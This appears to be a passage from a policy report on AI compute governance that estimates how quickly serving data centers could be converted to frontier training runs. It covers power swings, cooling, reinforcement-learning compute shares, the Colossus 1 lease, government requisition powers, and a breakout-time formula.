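Grid operators have begun to record oscillations from data centers. ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, lists a 23-hertz event in Texas between July and October 2024 and two events on Dominion Energy's network, one at 14.7 hertz and one at 1 to 11 hertz. The 23-hertz and 14.7-hertz events were well above the main frequency band for training steps, so something other than training may have caused them. Vanfretti (2026) analyzed unexpected swings at a data center substation on Dominion's grid and concluded that they looked like repeated cycling of the load rather than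 grid instability.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, warns in its *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) that large loads, including AI training, can force oscillations of 0.1 to 30 hertz in the grid. Chatterjee (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives a wider range, up to 59 hertz. There is no agreed limit on how large such an oscillation can be before it threatens the grid.

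The damage could also extend beyond the site. ESIG, an association of grid specialists, warns that oscillations from AI training clusters could damage equipment, disconnect generators and start cascading outages. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) points out that utilities built local feeders, transformers and protective equipment for factories, whose demand changes much more smoothly than a training cluster's.

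### How operators smooth the swings

The quickest remedy is to run useless calculations on the chips during the pauses to keep their power draw from falling. Microsoft's version, Firefly, monitors each GPU and runs matrix multiplications when its activity drops. This slows the real training by less than 5%, but the monitoring uses many CPU cores.

Meta's version runs all the time and backs off wherever it detects that the training job needs the same circuits. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GB200 and slows training by less than 3%. On one of Meta's large training clusters, it eliminated the power pulses from training. Meta's engineers turn it on with a single setting. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software that the company deployed on its existing machines.

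Newer Nvidia hardware can smooth some of the power swings itself. On the GB200, the operator can set a minimum power level and limit how quickly the draw rises or falls. Choukse and colleagues simulated this with a minimum of 90% of the chip's rated power and found that the run would use 10.5% more energy.

The feature wears out with use. Oracle expects it to last one or two years, while Choukse and colleagues expect a reasonable lifespan relative to a GPU's usual five years. Either lifespan would outlast a training run of a few months.

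Energy storage in the racks avoids the waste. It charges when the chips pause and discharges when they resume, which can also lower the site's peak demand. On an oversubscribed site, this could let the operator run more chips from the same supply. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that turns an 80% drop in power draw into a gradual change lasting tens of seconds. But the operator has to buy and install new equipment, and covering the start and end of a whole training job would take a lot of storage. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend combining rack storage with smoothing on the GPUs, and adding larger batteries at future sites.

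Some utilities set limits on power swings that are hard to meet. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 100-megawatt job whose power may vary by no more than 10 megawatts. The GB200's smoothing can't meet this limit alone, because its power floor can be set no higher than 90% of rated power and the chip can briefly spike to 110%. Adding filler software could close the gap.

An operator that ignored the limits could face penalties or an order to reduce its demand. *EasyRider* reports that some new data center projects have been refused because of the instability that training could cause. An existing site is already connected, so a utility could intervene only after the run began, unless the operator had asked for permission.

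#### Whether a conversion needs a new grid review

In its May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, NERC tells grid planners to ask whether a site will do AI training or inference and how quickly its demand can change. NERC also says that repurposing a site for a significantly different application, such as turning a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine into an AI training site, should trigger a new review. A change from inference to training would probably qualify, because the two differ in their power swings.

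NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the alert followed large drops in demand and oscillations that developed within seconds, too fast for grid staff to respond. The alert isn't binding, but E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that NERC plans to write binding standards by the end of the year, which could take effect in 2027 if federal regulators approve them. A review would delay an operator that followed the rules, but a party breaking a training ban might skip it.

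Starting the run should be easier for the grid than starting up a new site, because a busy serving site already draws much of its maximum power. At a 100-megawatt site, the run would add perhaps 20 to 40 megawatts. NVIDIA notes that generators can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, but the operator could add the load gradually by starting the machines in groups.

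### Heat and rack density

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A cooling system that can handle every rack at full power can therefore support training as well as inference. The site's total heat can't exceed its power supply, and operators can stay within that limit by capping the chips' power or switching some off.

Cooling could limit a training run if the operator sized it for the average inference load. A site that could continuously remove only 79% of the heat from a full load would have to run about a fifth fewer chips in training, even if it had enough electricity. Patel and colleagues say that heavy oversubscription could make cooling a bottleneck, but they didn't encounter this at the levels they considered.

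Hot weather also reduces the power available for computing. At Meta's site, each switchboard supplies about 3 megawatts, of which the planners set aside 300 kilowatts for cooling and other mechanical equipment. On some summer days, that equipment briefly needed more. A months-long training run would probably include such days, and the operator might have to lower the GPUs' power for a few hours.

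Cooling becomes a constraint when the operator puts more power in each rack. As a rule of thumb, ordinary room air can cool a rack drawing up to about 20 kilowatts. Careful airflow or chilled rack doors can raise that to perhaps 40 or 50. Above that, operators generally bring liquid to the chips, which allows more than 100 kilowatts per rack.

Meta budgets 17.7 kilowatts for an air-cooled rack with 16 H100s and 49.6 kilowatts for a rack with 36 GB200s at 960 watts each. The GB200s need liquid cooling. Nvidia's standard design puts 72 of them in one rack, which would draw around 100 kilowatts at the same power per GPU.

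Meta installed its GB200s in a traditional air-cooled building with no central liquid cooling. Two cooling racks beside each GPU rack circulate liquid through the hot components and release the heat into the room's air. The cooling racks add about 3% to the servers' power use. Averaged over all three racks, the heat comes to about 17 kilowatts per rack, almost the same as for the H100s. The main drawback is the extra floor space the cooling racks take up.

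A cooling retrofit is necessary only for new, denser hardware, so a party in a hurry would use the racks it already had. Public figures for the cost and duration of retrofits are scarce. A rough guess for a 100-megawatt site is $100 million to $300 million and six to twelve months, including time to order pumps, pipes and heat exchangers. The site's accelerators would cost about $2.2 billion at the MIRI draft's price for H100s, so the retrofit's delay would be a bigger obstacle than its cost.

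### A 100-megawatt serving site

An AI data center needs an estimated 1.4 kilowatts or so per GPU, twice an H100's own rating, because it also has to power processors, networks, cooling and other equipment. This estimate is based on Colossus 1, the Memphis site where Anthropic now rents capacity. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) lists the site at more than 300 megawatts and roughly 220,000 GPUs. Meta's planning figures of 108,000 H100s on a 150-megawatt site give the same result.

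A 100-megawatt site could therefore run about 71,400 GPUs at full power. If the operator had built it for inference with 30% oversubscription, it would have about 92,900 GPUs. Running all of them at full power for training would take 130 megawatts, so the operator would have two main options.

The operator can either switch off 21,400 GPUs, or 23% of the total, and train on the rest at full speed, or train on all of them with 23% less power each, about 1.08 kilowatts. The table shows the results, counting each GPU as one H100 and using the MIRI draft's rate of about 10^15 useful operations per second.

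| Choice | GPUs in use | Equivalent at full speed | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough power for every GPU | 92,900 | 92,900 | 125 days |
| Cap all, losing 10% of speed | 92,900 | 83,600 | 138 days |
| Cap all, losing 20% of speed | 92,900 | 74,300 | 156 days |
| Switch off the surplus | 71,400 | 71,400 | 162 days |

Capping GPU power is better than switching off machines as long as it reduces speed by less than 23%. A 10% loss matches Patel and colleagues' tests, but it assumes that the rest of the server's power falls along with the GPUs'. If most of that power stays constant, the GPUs need much deeper caps and the loss is probably nearer 20%. The operator might then do best to switch off some machines and cap the others moderately.

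Power limits would therefore add two to five weeks to a run of 10^27 FLOP at this site, but less than an hour to a run at the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP. A site without oversubscription would have 71,400 GPUs to begin with and could train on all of them.

Adding 30 megawatts of supply would avoid the loss, but the operator probably couldn't do it in time. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) puts the wait for transformers and circuit breakers from American manufacturers at about three years. By then, the operator could have completed the run several times on the existing supply.

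### Which limits could stop a run

The site's total power supply caps how many chips can train at once, but chips within that limit can still train. At a heavily oversubscribed site, the cap reduces the yield by 10% to 23%, and uneven power distribution inside the building might reduce it by a few percent more. At sites built to run either inference or training, the loss is close to zero.

Power swings are more likely to stop a run outright, because a utility could disconnect a site that was endangering the grid. A firm acting alone faces more of this risk than a state, which could order the utility to keep supplying power. But any operator with access to filler software could remove most of the swings by giving up a few percent of its training speed. Setting the power caps and testing that software on a large cluster might take one or two weeks, and the operator could do both while its engineers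 prepared the training job.

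## Training that consists mostly of inference

The network and power limits described so far apply mainly to pre-training. In reinforcement learning (RL), most of the chips generate text with the current version of the model, much as they do for customers. RL now makes up a large part of frontier training, so serving sites are better suited to frontier training than those limits suggest. Ordinary inference can also raise capability without RL, by producing training data or by letting a model work longer on each task.

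### One RL run, step by step

Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-2 with one central cluster and volunteers' GPUs around the world, so the stages of its RL run are easy to tell apart. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a cycle with four stages:

1. The volunteers' machines generated 16 attempts at each of 256 mathematics and programming problems, or 4,096 attempts in all.
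2. Software scored each attempt, mainly by checking the answer or running the program against tests.
3. The central cluster compared the attempts at each problem and updated the weights to make the better ones more likely.
4. The cluster sent the new weights, 62 gigabytes of them, back to the volunteers. This took 14 minutes on average.

If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, the model learns almost nothing from them, because none is better than the others. Prime Intellect's system therefore kept generating attempts until it had a full batch of useful problems, which increased the amount of inference.

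The stages overlapped, so the volunteers' machines often used slightly old weights. In tests on a smaller model, attempts generated with weights up to four steps old worked as well as those generated with current weights.

Newer runs follow the same cycle with longer tasks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion parameters, trained to write software and use tools. Half of its attempts took more than about 12 minutes, and some took over six hours. The machines loaded new weights after every update, even in the middle of an attempt. The average token came from weights five versions old.

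### How the computing divides

Generation uses most of the compute in most published RL runs. The table adds three models to INTELLECT-2 and Beam. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) covers Prime Intellect's next model, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) covers a small project, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) covers a $2.6 million run on thousands of GPUs.

| Model | Generating attempts | Updating weights | Measured by |
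|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | about 80% | about 20% | Computing |
| INTELLECT-3 | 73% | 27% | Servers |
| Beam | 80–84% | 16–20% | GPUs |
| CantoneseLLM v2 | 81–87% | 13–19%, including other steps | Time per step |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 43.8% | 43.5%, plus 12.7% for grading | Cost |

MiMo is the exception, though its grader probably runs a model too, which would bring inference to 56.5%. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues found in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) that generation took 49% of step time with shorter answers and 58% with longer ones. They cite other studies with figures from about 70% to over 90%.

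These shares could fall as generation gets faster. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times faster by having a small model draft tokens for the main model to check. Updating the weights took as long as before.

In an RL run, generating attempts takes more chip time than updating the model, even though updating takes about three times as much arithmetic per token. This is because decoding leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle and developers discard many attempts. An RL run therefore performs fewer FLOP per chip-hour than pre-training does.

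With a four-to-one split, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would use about 80,000 for generation and 20,000 for updates. Only the 20,000 used for updates would need a network suited to training and memory for gradients and optimizer data. The rest could include inference chips such as Google's TPU 8i. Power limits would probably also slow an oversubscribed site less than in pre-training, since decoding draws less power.

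### RL's share of frontier training

The leading labs do not publish how they divide training compute between pre-training and RL. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for RL as for pre-training in developing Grok 4, with about 10^26 FLOP going to post-training. Ord doubts that this improved the model much, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

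Reflection AI pre-trained Beam on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, then used about 10,500 for RL over about four weeks. If all of them ran throughout, RL took 2.2 times as much GPU time as pre-training. RL's share of the FLOP was probably smaller than its share of GPU time, because decoding leaves arithmetic capacity idle.

Research on small models gives little reason to expect RL's share of training compute to keep rising. According to *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best plan gives pre-training the largest share, and RL's share first rises and then falls as the budget grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best RL share for a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Neither result is strong evidence about models thousands of times larger. Half is a reasonable working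 figure for RL's share at the frontier, but the true share could be well above or below it.

### Generated training data

A finished model can generate training data for the next one. INTELLECT-3's first round of fine-tuning used datasets totaling about 217 billion tokens, including reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 model. At the speed LMSYS measured for a model of R1's type, 100,000 H100s could generate that many tokens in about 13 minutes, and 23.8 trillion tokens, the size of Beam's pre-training dataset, in about a day. Generating long reasoning would be slower, and developers would discard much of the output.

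Generating high-quality training data is harder than generating a lot of data. Ord suggests having a model use extra inference to write proofs and programs, then testing the results and keeping the best. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. For essays and other open-ended work, a developer would need several rounds of editing and assessment, and would be less certain that the results were good.

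If an agreement restricted only training runs, the operator of a serving site could legally build up such data before any breach. The data would improve a later run or save time preparing for it, but the operator would still have to do the training.

Ord also describes a cycle that could make generated data more powerful. The developer uses extra inference to get better answers from a model, trains the model to give answers of that quality without the extra inference, and repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. The program searched possible moves to play better than its model could alone, and DeepMind trained the model to predict the search's choices. After 29 million games, the model played at a professional level without searching.

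As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a lab do this successfully with language models, and he warned that progress might soon stall. Beam's developers did something similar on a small scale when they fine-tuned the model on correct attempts by an earlier version.

### More inference on each task

A model often does better if it can reason for longer or make several attempts. A ban on training would not cover this.

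Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 10^1.4, or 25, times as much inference compute. The study came out of a MIRI fellowship and gives the author's own views. It combines published benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute.

The estimate comes from GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70%, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many tokens, so the quoted counts don't support the headline figure of 25. The study also counts tokens rather than computing. Smaller models usually need less computing per token, so the increase in computing may be less than 14-fold.

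Other estimates are close to 25, but they are not fully independent. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI had earlier estimated that matching a tenfold increase in pre-training takes 10 to 100 times as much inference. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's argument, draws on their work for a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training. By that rule, matching a tenfold increase in pre-training takes about 27 times as much inference.

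The exchange rate between inference and training compute also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens on a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on a test of tool use. For some of the harder tasks, extra inference is therefore a poor substitute for training.

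Ord argues that inference scaling complicates limits on training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's legal limit, might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference. The rule of thumb gives almost the same result, 10^26.8.

A site that could normally complete a million tasks a day would complete only 100, so this would be practical only for a few important tasks. Performance also tends to level off as models use more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus among models from every period studied, although newer models could usually use more tokens before reaching them. The study did not cover making many attempts and selecting the best, which might allow performance to keep improving for longer.

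Ord does not recommend abandoning compute limits, because models with more training also benefit from extra inference. He raises the option of a lower limit for models specially trained to use a lot of inference, though this would complicate the rules.

### The head start from an existing model

Further training of an existing model takes less compute than training an equally capable one from scratch. A party that has a frontier model has already done much of the work, like a country with a stock of partly enriched uranium.

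Prime Intellect needed less compute to develop INTELLECT-3 because it started from a base model that the Chinese company Z.ai had pre-trained. Assuming 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the first round of fine-tuning took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a fifth of what the MIRI draft allows for further training of older models. After more fine-tuning and RL, INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model on all six benchmarks that Senghaas and colleagues report. On a 2024 mathematics competition, INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% and Z.ai's version scored 84.6%.

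RL may help less when the starting model has already had a lot of it. INTELLECT-2 raised its starting model's score on the same competition only from 76.6% to 78.8%, and got slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that larger gains would probably need a better base model or better training tasks. They also found the heavily trained model less stable in further training. But both Beam and INTELLECT-3 were still improving when their RL runs ended.

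For a run of 10^27 FLOP divided equally between pre-training and RL, starting from a suitable existing base model would save half the FLOP. At the MIRI draft's rates, the time on 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall from nearly four months to just under two. With Beam's division of GPU time, the saving would be about a third of that time. Both figures assume that the base model is as good as the one the run would have produced. A party that wanted a better one would still have to do more pre-training.

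### What this means for limits on training

An agreement that limits the data traffic of pre-training, for example by capping bandwidth, would constrain reinforcement learning less than pre-training. INTELLECT-2's cluster sent out 62 gigabytes of weights about every 22 minutes. Conventional pre-training of a model that size would exchange about as much gradient data at every step, and a step might last only ten seconds.

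A limit on total FLOP could still cover RL if it counted generation as part of the run. Ord says the EU's AI Act already counts inference used during training. A rule that counted only weight updates would miss about four-fifths of the chip time in a run like Beam's.

RL still has requirements that ordinary serving does not, including a capable base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports experiments in which switching to RL early did not make up for weaker pre-training. An effective ban on pre-training would therefore still limit what RL could achieve, because developers would have only the base models they already had.

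RL also needs frequent weight updates, which require a cluster suited to conventional training. Beam's training cluster had up to 1,920 GB300s, with 400 gigabits per second between racks for each GPU. The machines generating attempts must receive new weights regularly, whereas a site serving a finished model can keep the same weights for months. If updates are too slow, the attempts become less useful, and Prime Intellect discarded any that spanned more than eight versions of INTELLECT-3's weights.

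The generating software needs changes too. Gholipour and colleagues point out that it must calculate each token's probability consistently with the training software, or the updates can go wrong. The developer also needs suitable tasks and reliable ways to score them. Reflection AI filtered several million tasks down to nearly a million, and ran the programs for its model's attempts on more than 20 separate clusters. A frontier developer already has most of this, so these requirements would delay its conversion much less than they would delay one by a government or cloud company starting without a developer's help.

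## How operators already move machines between serving and training

Some companies move GPUs between serving and training every day. Their experience is the best public evidence of how long conversion takes, though it comes from clusters of a few thousand GPUs. The largest known handover, of the Colossus 1 site in Memphis, was from training to serving. Together with failure records from large training runs, these cases suggest that a site with a back-end network could take anywhere from hours to about five weeks to start a prohibited run.

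### Borrowing idle machines

Demand for most AI services falls at night, which leaves some servers spare. Facebook was already training models on these servers by 2018, according to *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (Hazelwood et al.).

DeepSeek moves H800 GPUs between serving its main models and training. According to the company's account, which *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) repeats, it serves from all its inference machines during the day, then releases some of them at night for research and training. In the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, the service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average. With eight GPUs in each server, that is 2,224 GPUs at the peak and about 1,814 on average.

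If DeepSeek released every server it didn't need, it freed an average of about 410 GPUs, or 18% of the peak. At the MIRI draft's rates, 410 GPUs would take four weeks to reach the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP and 77 years to reach 10^27. That is far too few GPUs for a frontier run, but the nightly releases show that a developer can switch the same machines between serving and training every day without changing any hardware. DeepSeek didn't report how long each switch takes, or whether the released machines work together on one large job.

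ByteDance has published more about how such lending works. *Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheduler (software that assigns jobs to machines) for two of the company's clusters. One had 3,544 GPUs for training, and the other had 4,160 for inference. The share of inference GPUs in use ranged from 42% in the quietest hours to 95% at the peak, while training jobs waited an average of 51 minutes for machines.

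Every five minutes, Lyra checks how many servers the inference cluster can spare. It lends whole servers, keeps 2% of the inference cluster in reserve for sudden demand, and uses a forecast of the next five minutes to decide when to take servers back. To take them back, it first shrinks training jobs that can run on a varying number of machines. If that doesn't free enough servers, it interrupts other jobs, choosing servers that keep the number of interrupted jobs as low as possible.

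In a simulation based on 15 days of real jobs, the average wait fell from 51 minutes to 34, and the average time to finish a job fell from 4.6 hours to 3.1. The share of all GPUs in use rose from 52% to 65%. The improvement was smaller in a test on 64 real GPUs, where jobs finished 1.22 times faster. About 9% of the jobs in that test were interrupted, which added an average of 63 seconds to each. An earlier version of the paper, *Aryl* (2022), reported similar simulation results.

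The 63-second figure is weak evidence about a frontier run. ByteDance's inference cluster consisted mainly of Nvidia T4s, which have a fifth of an H100's memory, and only 21% of the training jobs could use any type of GPU. Lyra also lends servers only within one data center. Its jobs were small enough to fit on whatever servers were free, whereas a large pre-training run needs tens of thousands of chips to work together for weeks. But a party that had stopped serving customers would not have to return the machines each morning, as Lyra does.

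### The Colossus 1 lease

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus 1 for training. The first phase took 122 days, and Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) called the site the largest fully operational cluster that could work as a single machine, leaving aside Google's multi-site training. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that it holds 276,000 H100-equivalents, a mixture of H100s, H200s and newer B200s, with 340 megawatts of IT power. SpaceX acquired the site when it bought xAI in early 2026.

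On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would lease the whole site. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it said it would have access to more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts "within the month", to increase capacity for subscribers to its Claude chatbot. Anthropic's Tom Brown wrote that it would begin ramping up Claude inference there within days, according to Techopedia.

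On May 20, Brown announced that Anthropic was expanding the deal, adding capacity at the newer Colossus 2 site throughout June, as HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports. SpaceX's stock market filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, lists the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity ramped up. A revised version of the filing gives the total as about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites.

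The handover therefore took at most about eight weeks if it kept to the filing's schedule, and probably less for Colossus 1 alone. Neither company has published when all 220,000 GPUs were serving Claude. Epoch AI assumes a June 1 start, based on Anthropic's announcement.

It is less clear how much the site's purpose changed. Willison (2026) reports in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk wrote that SpaceX had moved its training to Colossus 2 before agreeing to the lease. Willison suggests that Colossus 1 may have been serving xAI's Grok models by then, because just before the deal was announced, xAI gave customers less than two weeks' notice that it was retiring several models. Anthropic's statements mention only inference, but IDC describes the lease as covering training too.

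SpaceX also had technical reasons to rent the site out. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the company struggled to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The site's network was aging, and its mixture of chips made the work harder. 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced models on all three campuses together, but the older chips would have slowed down the faster ones.

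The trouble probably came from the equipment. Distance alone can't explain it, since light crosses 10 miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond and Microsoft has linked campuses 700 miles apart. SpaceX decided that renting out the site was worth more than fixing the problem. A government set on a prohibited run might choose to fix it, or might use Colossus 1 by itself.

The lease is good evidence that a very large site can change hands in weeks, but weaker evidence about conversion to training, because serving is easier to start. Anthropic could use the first racks while still preparing the rest, and a faulty machine would interrupt only the requests it was handling, whereas in conventional training one can stop the whole job. Colossus 1 also had a training network from the beginning, which many serving sites may lack. It would be a much better test if SpaceX or Anthropic moved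 the site back to training.

### Stages of an open conversion

The table gives rough estimates for an open conversion of a site with about 100,000 accelerators and a back-end network. They apply only if the party already has training data and software that works on the site's chips.

| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Ending customer service | Minutes | 2 weeks |
| Testing machines and the network | 6 hours | 2 weeks |
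| Loading data, during the tests | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Starting the run | 2 hours | 1 week |
| Reaching stable operation | 1 day | 3 weeks |

An operator can end service almost immediately by refusing new requests, since most of those in progress finish within minutes. The two-week figure allows for about as much notice as xAI gave its customers in May. An operator could use that time to prepare, and a party breaking an agreement might give no notice.

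Testing takes longer at a site that has only served customers. A weak link that slightly delays some answers could hold up every chip in a training run, so technicians need to find and replace any weak links first. They also need to test the power caps and smoothing software. This work accounts for the two weeks in the table. A site that trained a model recently could skip most of it.

Text data is quick to load. At four bytes per token, the 23.8 trillion tokens used to pre-train Reflection AI's Beam model would take up about 95 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could deliver them in about two hours, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could do it in less than a day. Images and video would take longer.

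A developer that has recently trained on the same kind of chips could start a run within hours. If the number of chips or the network layout is different this time, it might need several days to decide how to divide the model among the chips and to tune the software. If the training software doesn't yet support the chips, adding that support could take months, far longer than the range in the table.

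#### Failures in large runs

Starting a run is easier than keeping it going. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The machines still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because Meta had automated most of the recovery.

ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024) describes a run on more than 10,000 GPUs that restarted over 100 times in several weeks. Finding and diagnosing a fault took less than 10 minutes on average, and the run could recover its lost progress within another 15 minutes.

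If faults increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. With recovery as slow as ByteDance's, the run could lose most of its time. An operator would need faster recovery, or a method like Decoupled DiLoCo that lets other groups of chips continue when one fails. Epoch AI notes that xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 in February 2025, so this is achievable. But xAI had already operated a large cluster there for several months, and a team new to a site might need weeks to run jobs at that scale.

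#### Total delay

The run starts after about eight hours if every step takes its shortest time, and after five weeks if every step takes its longest. It becomes stable after about a day and a half in the first case and eight weeks in the second. A reasonable middle estimate of the time to reach stability is one week for a developer converting its own site, and a month or more for a government or cloud company that must bring in a developer's staff and software.

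Stability matters for a long training run but hardly at all for one that stops at the legal limit. A site of this size would need only three to ten hours to reach 10^24 FLOP and could do so despite several crashes. RL would also shorten the preparation, because only about a fifth of the machines would have to work as a training cluster.

If the machines have no back-end network, a full retrofit would add two months to a year, though the operator could start training sooner on slower links. xAI built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days, which suggests that a well-funded party with priority from suppliers could avoid the longest delays.

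### Who can order a conversion

In practice, an owner can cut off a tenant at any time, but breaking the contract may be expensive. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings on their leases. Under the June terms, either side could give 90 days' notice of termination after the first three months. Amendments described in October moved the earliest notice dates to January and March 2027, so SpaceX couldn't lawfully recover the capacity before about April 2027.

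SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It had reason to stress this, since it was arguing that its business didn't depend on Anthropic. But its other deals support the claim. In June, Reflection AI got immediate access to chips at Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

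In November, Musk responded to reports that Anthropic might stop renting SpaceX's machines in mid-2027 and said SpaceX would gladly take them back, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). He had earlier claimed a right to reclaim them if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

A tenant could convert a site faster than its owner could. If IDC is right that the lease covers training, Anthropic could move its rented machines from serving to training without ending any contract. It would only have to stop serving some of its customers.

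#### Government powers in the United States and China

The US government's main tool would be the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose principal powers Congress has to renew periodically. The act lets the president require companies to accept national defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also protects companies that comply from other customers' damages claims. An order for computing time would probably fit these powers, but it is doubtful that such an order could require a company to do what another act of Congress forbids. If Congress had written the training ban into law, the president might first need Congress to change that law.

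Seizing data centers outright would be harder. The act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952, eight weeks after President Truman seized the country's steel mills, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A court acting at the same speed could stop a four-month run at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but Colossus 2 could finish the same run in about eight days.

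China's government has broader powers. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, it can requisition civilian facilities and equipment once it has ordered mobilization, and owners must comply but are compensated. The Standing Committee of the national legislature normally decides whether to mobilize, but the cabinet and the military leadership can act first if the threat is direct. A public mobilization would alert other countries, but the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organizations to assist intelligence work, could let the government demand help more quietly.

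Beijing may not need either law for some sites, because state-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom run large data centers and already take instructions from the government. Private companies could cause delays if their engineers were slow to cooperate, but would have little chance of stopping a conversion in court.

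## Calculating the breakout time

A leading American developer that put half its chips into a prohibited run could match today's largest training runs in about three weeks, if it already knew how to train the model. A party secretly using 1% of China's chips would need more than five years, mostly because it would have far fewer chips.

### The formula

Breakout time = conversion delay + C / (N × p × u × e)

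The run takes C / (N × p × u × e) seconds. C is the FLOP the run requires, N is the number of chips converted, in H100-equivalents, and p is each chip's peak FLOP per second. Utilization, u, is the share of that peak the chips achieve at a well-connected site, and e is the share of that speed left after losses to slow links, power caps and pooling. Analysts estimate breakout time at uranium enrichment plants in much the same way.

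| Input | Working value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| C, to reach the legal limit | 10^24 FLOP | Set by the MIRI draft |
| C, to match a 2026 frontier run | 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 |
| p × u, the useful rate per H100-equivalent | 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second | 1.5 × 10^14 to 10^15 |
| e | 0.8 for a few sites, 0.7 for about ten, 0.4 for a hundred | 0.25 to 0.95 |
| Conversion delay, until the run is stable | One week for a developer, one month for a government | 1.5 days to 8 weeks |

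Peak throughput (p) and utilization (u) are safest to estimate together, because utilization depends on which peak it is measured against. When DeepSeek trained V3, each GPU performed 4.3 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That was 43% of its 16-bit peak but only 22% of its 8-bit peak, which is the one Epoch AI uses to define an H100-equivalent. The working value is slightly lower, at 40% of the 16-bit peak.

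Scher and colleagues assume the rate at the top of the range. The bottom allows for poor links and for reinforcement learning (RL). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training on H800s and a lower rate for RL. If half of a run's FLOP came from pre-training at 40% utilization and half from RL at 10%, the run's average utilization would be 16%.

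### A reference case

The times below use the working rate, with no conversion delay and no losses from links, power or pooling.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | 5,000 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | 9.5 months |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

Sixteen H100s is the MIRI draft's limit for an unregistered cluster. At the draft's faster rate, all of these times would be 60% shorter.

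### How large frontier runs are in 2026

The reference case uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. It is also out of date, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and developers have since trained larger models without publishing their compute.

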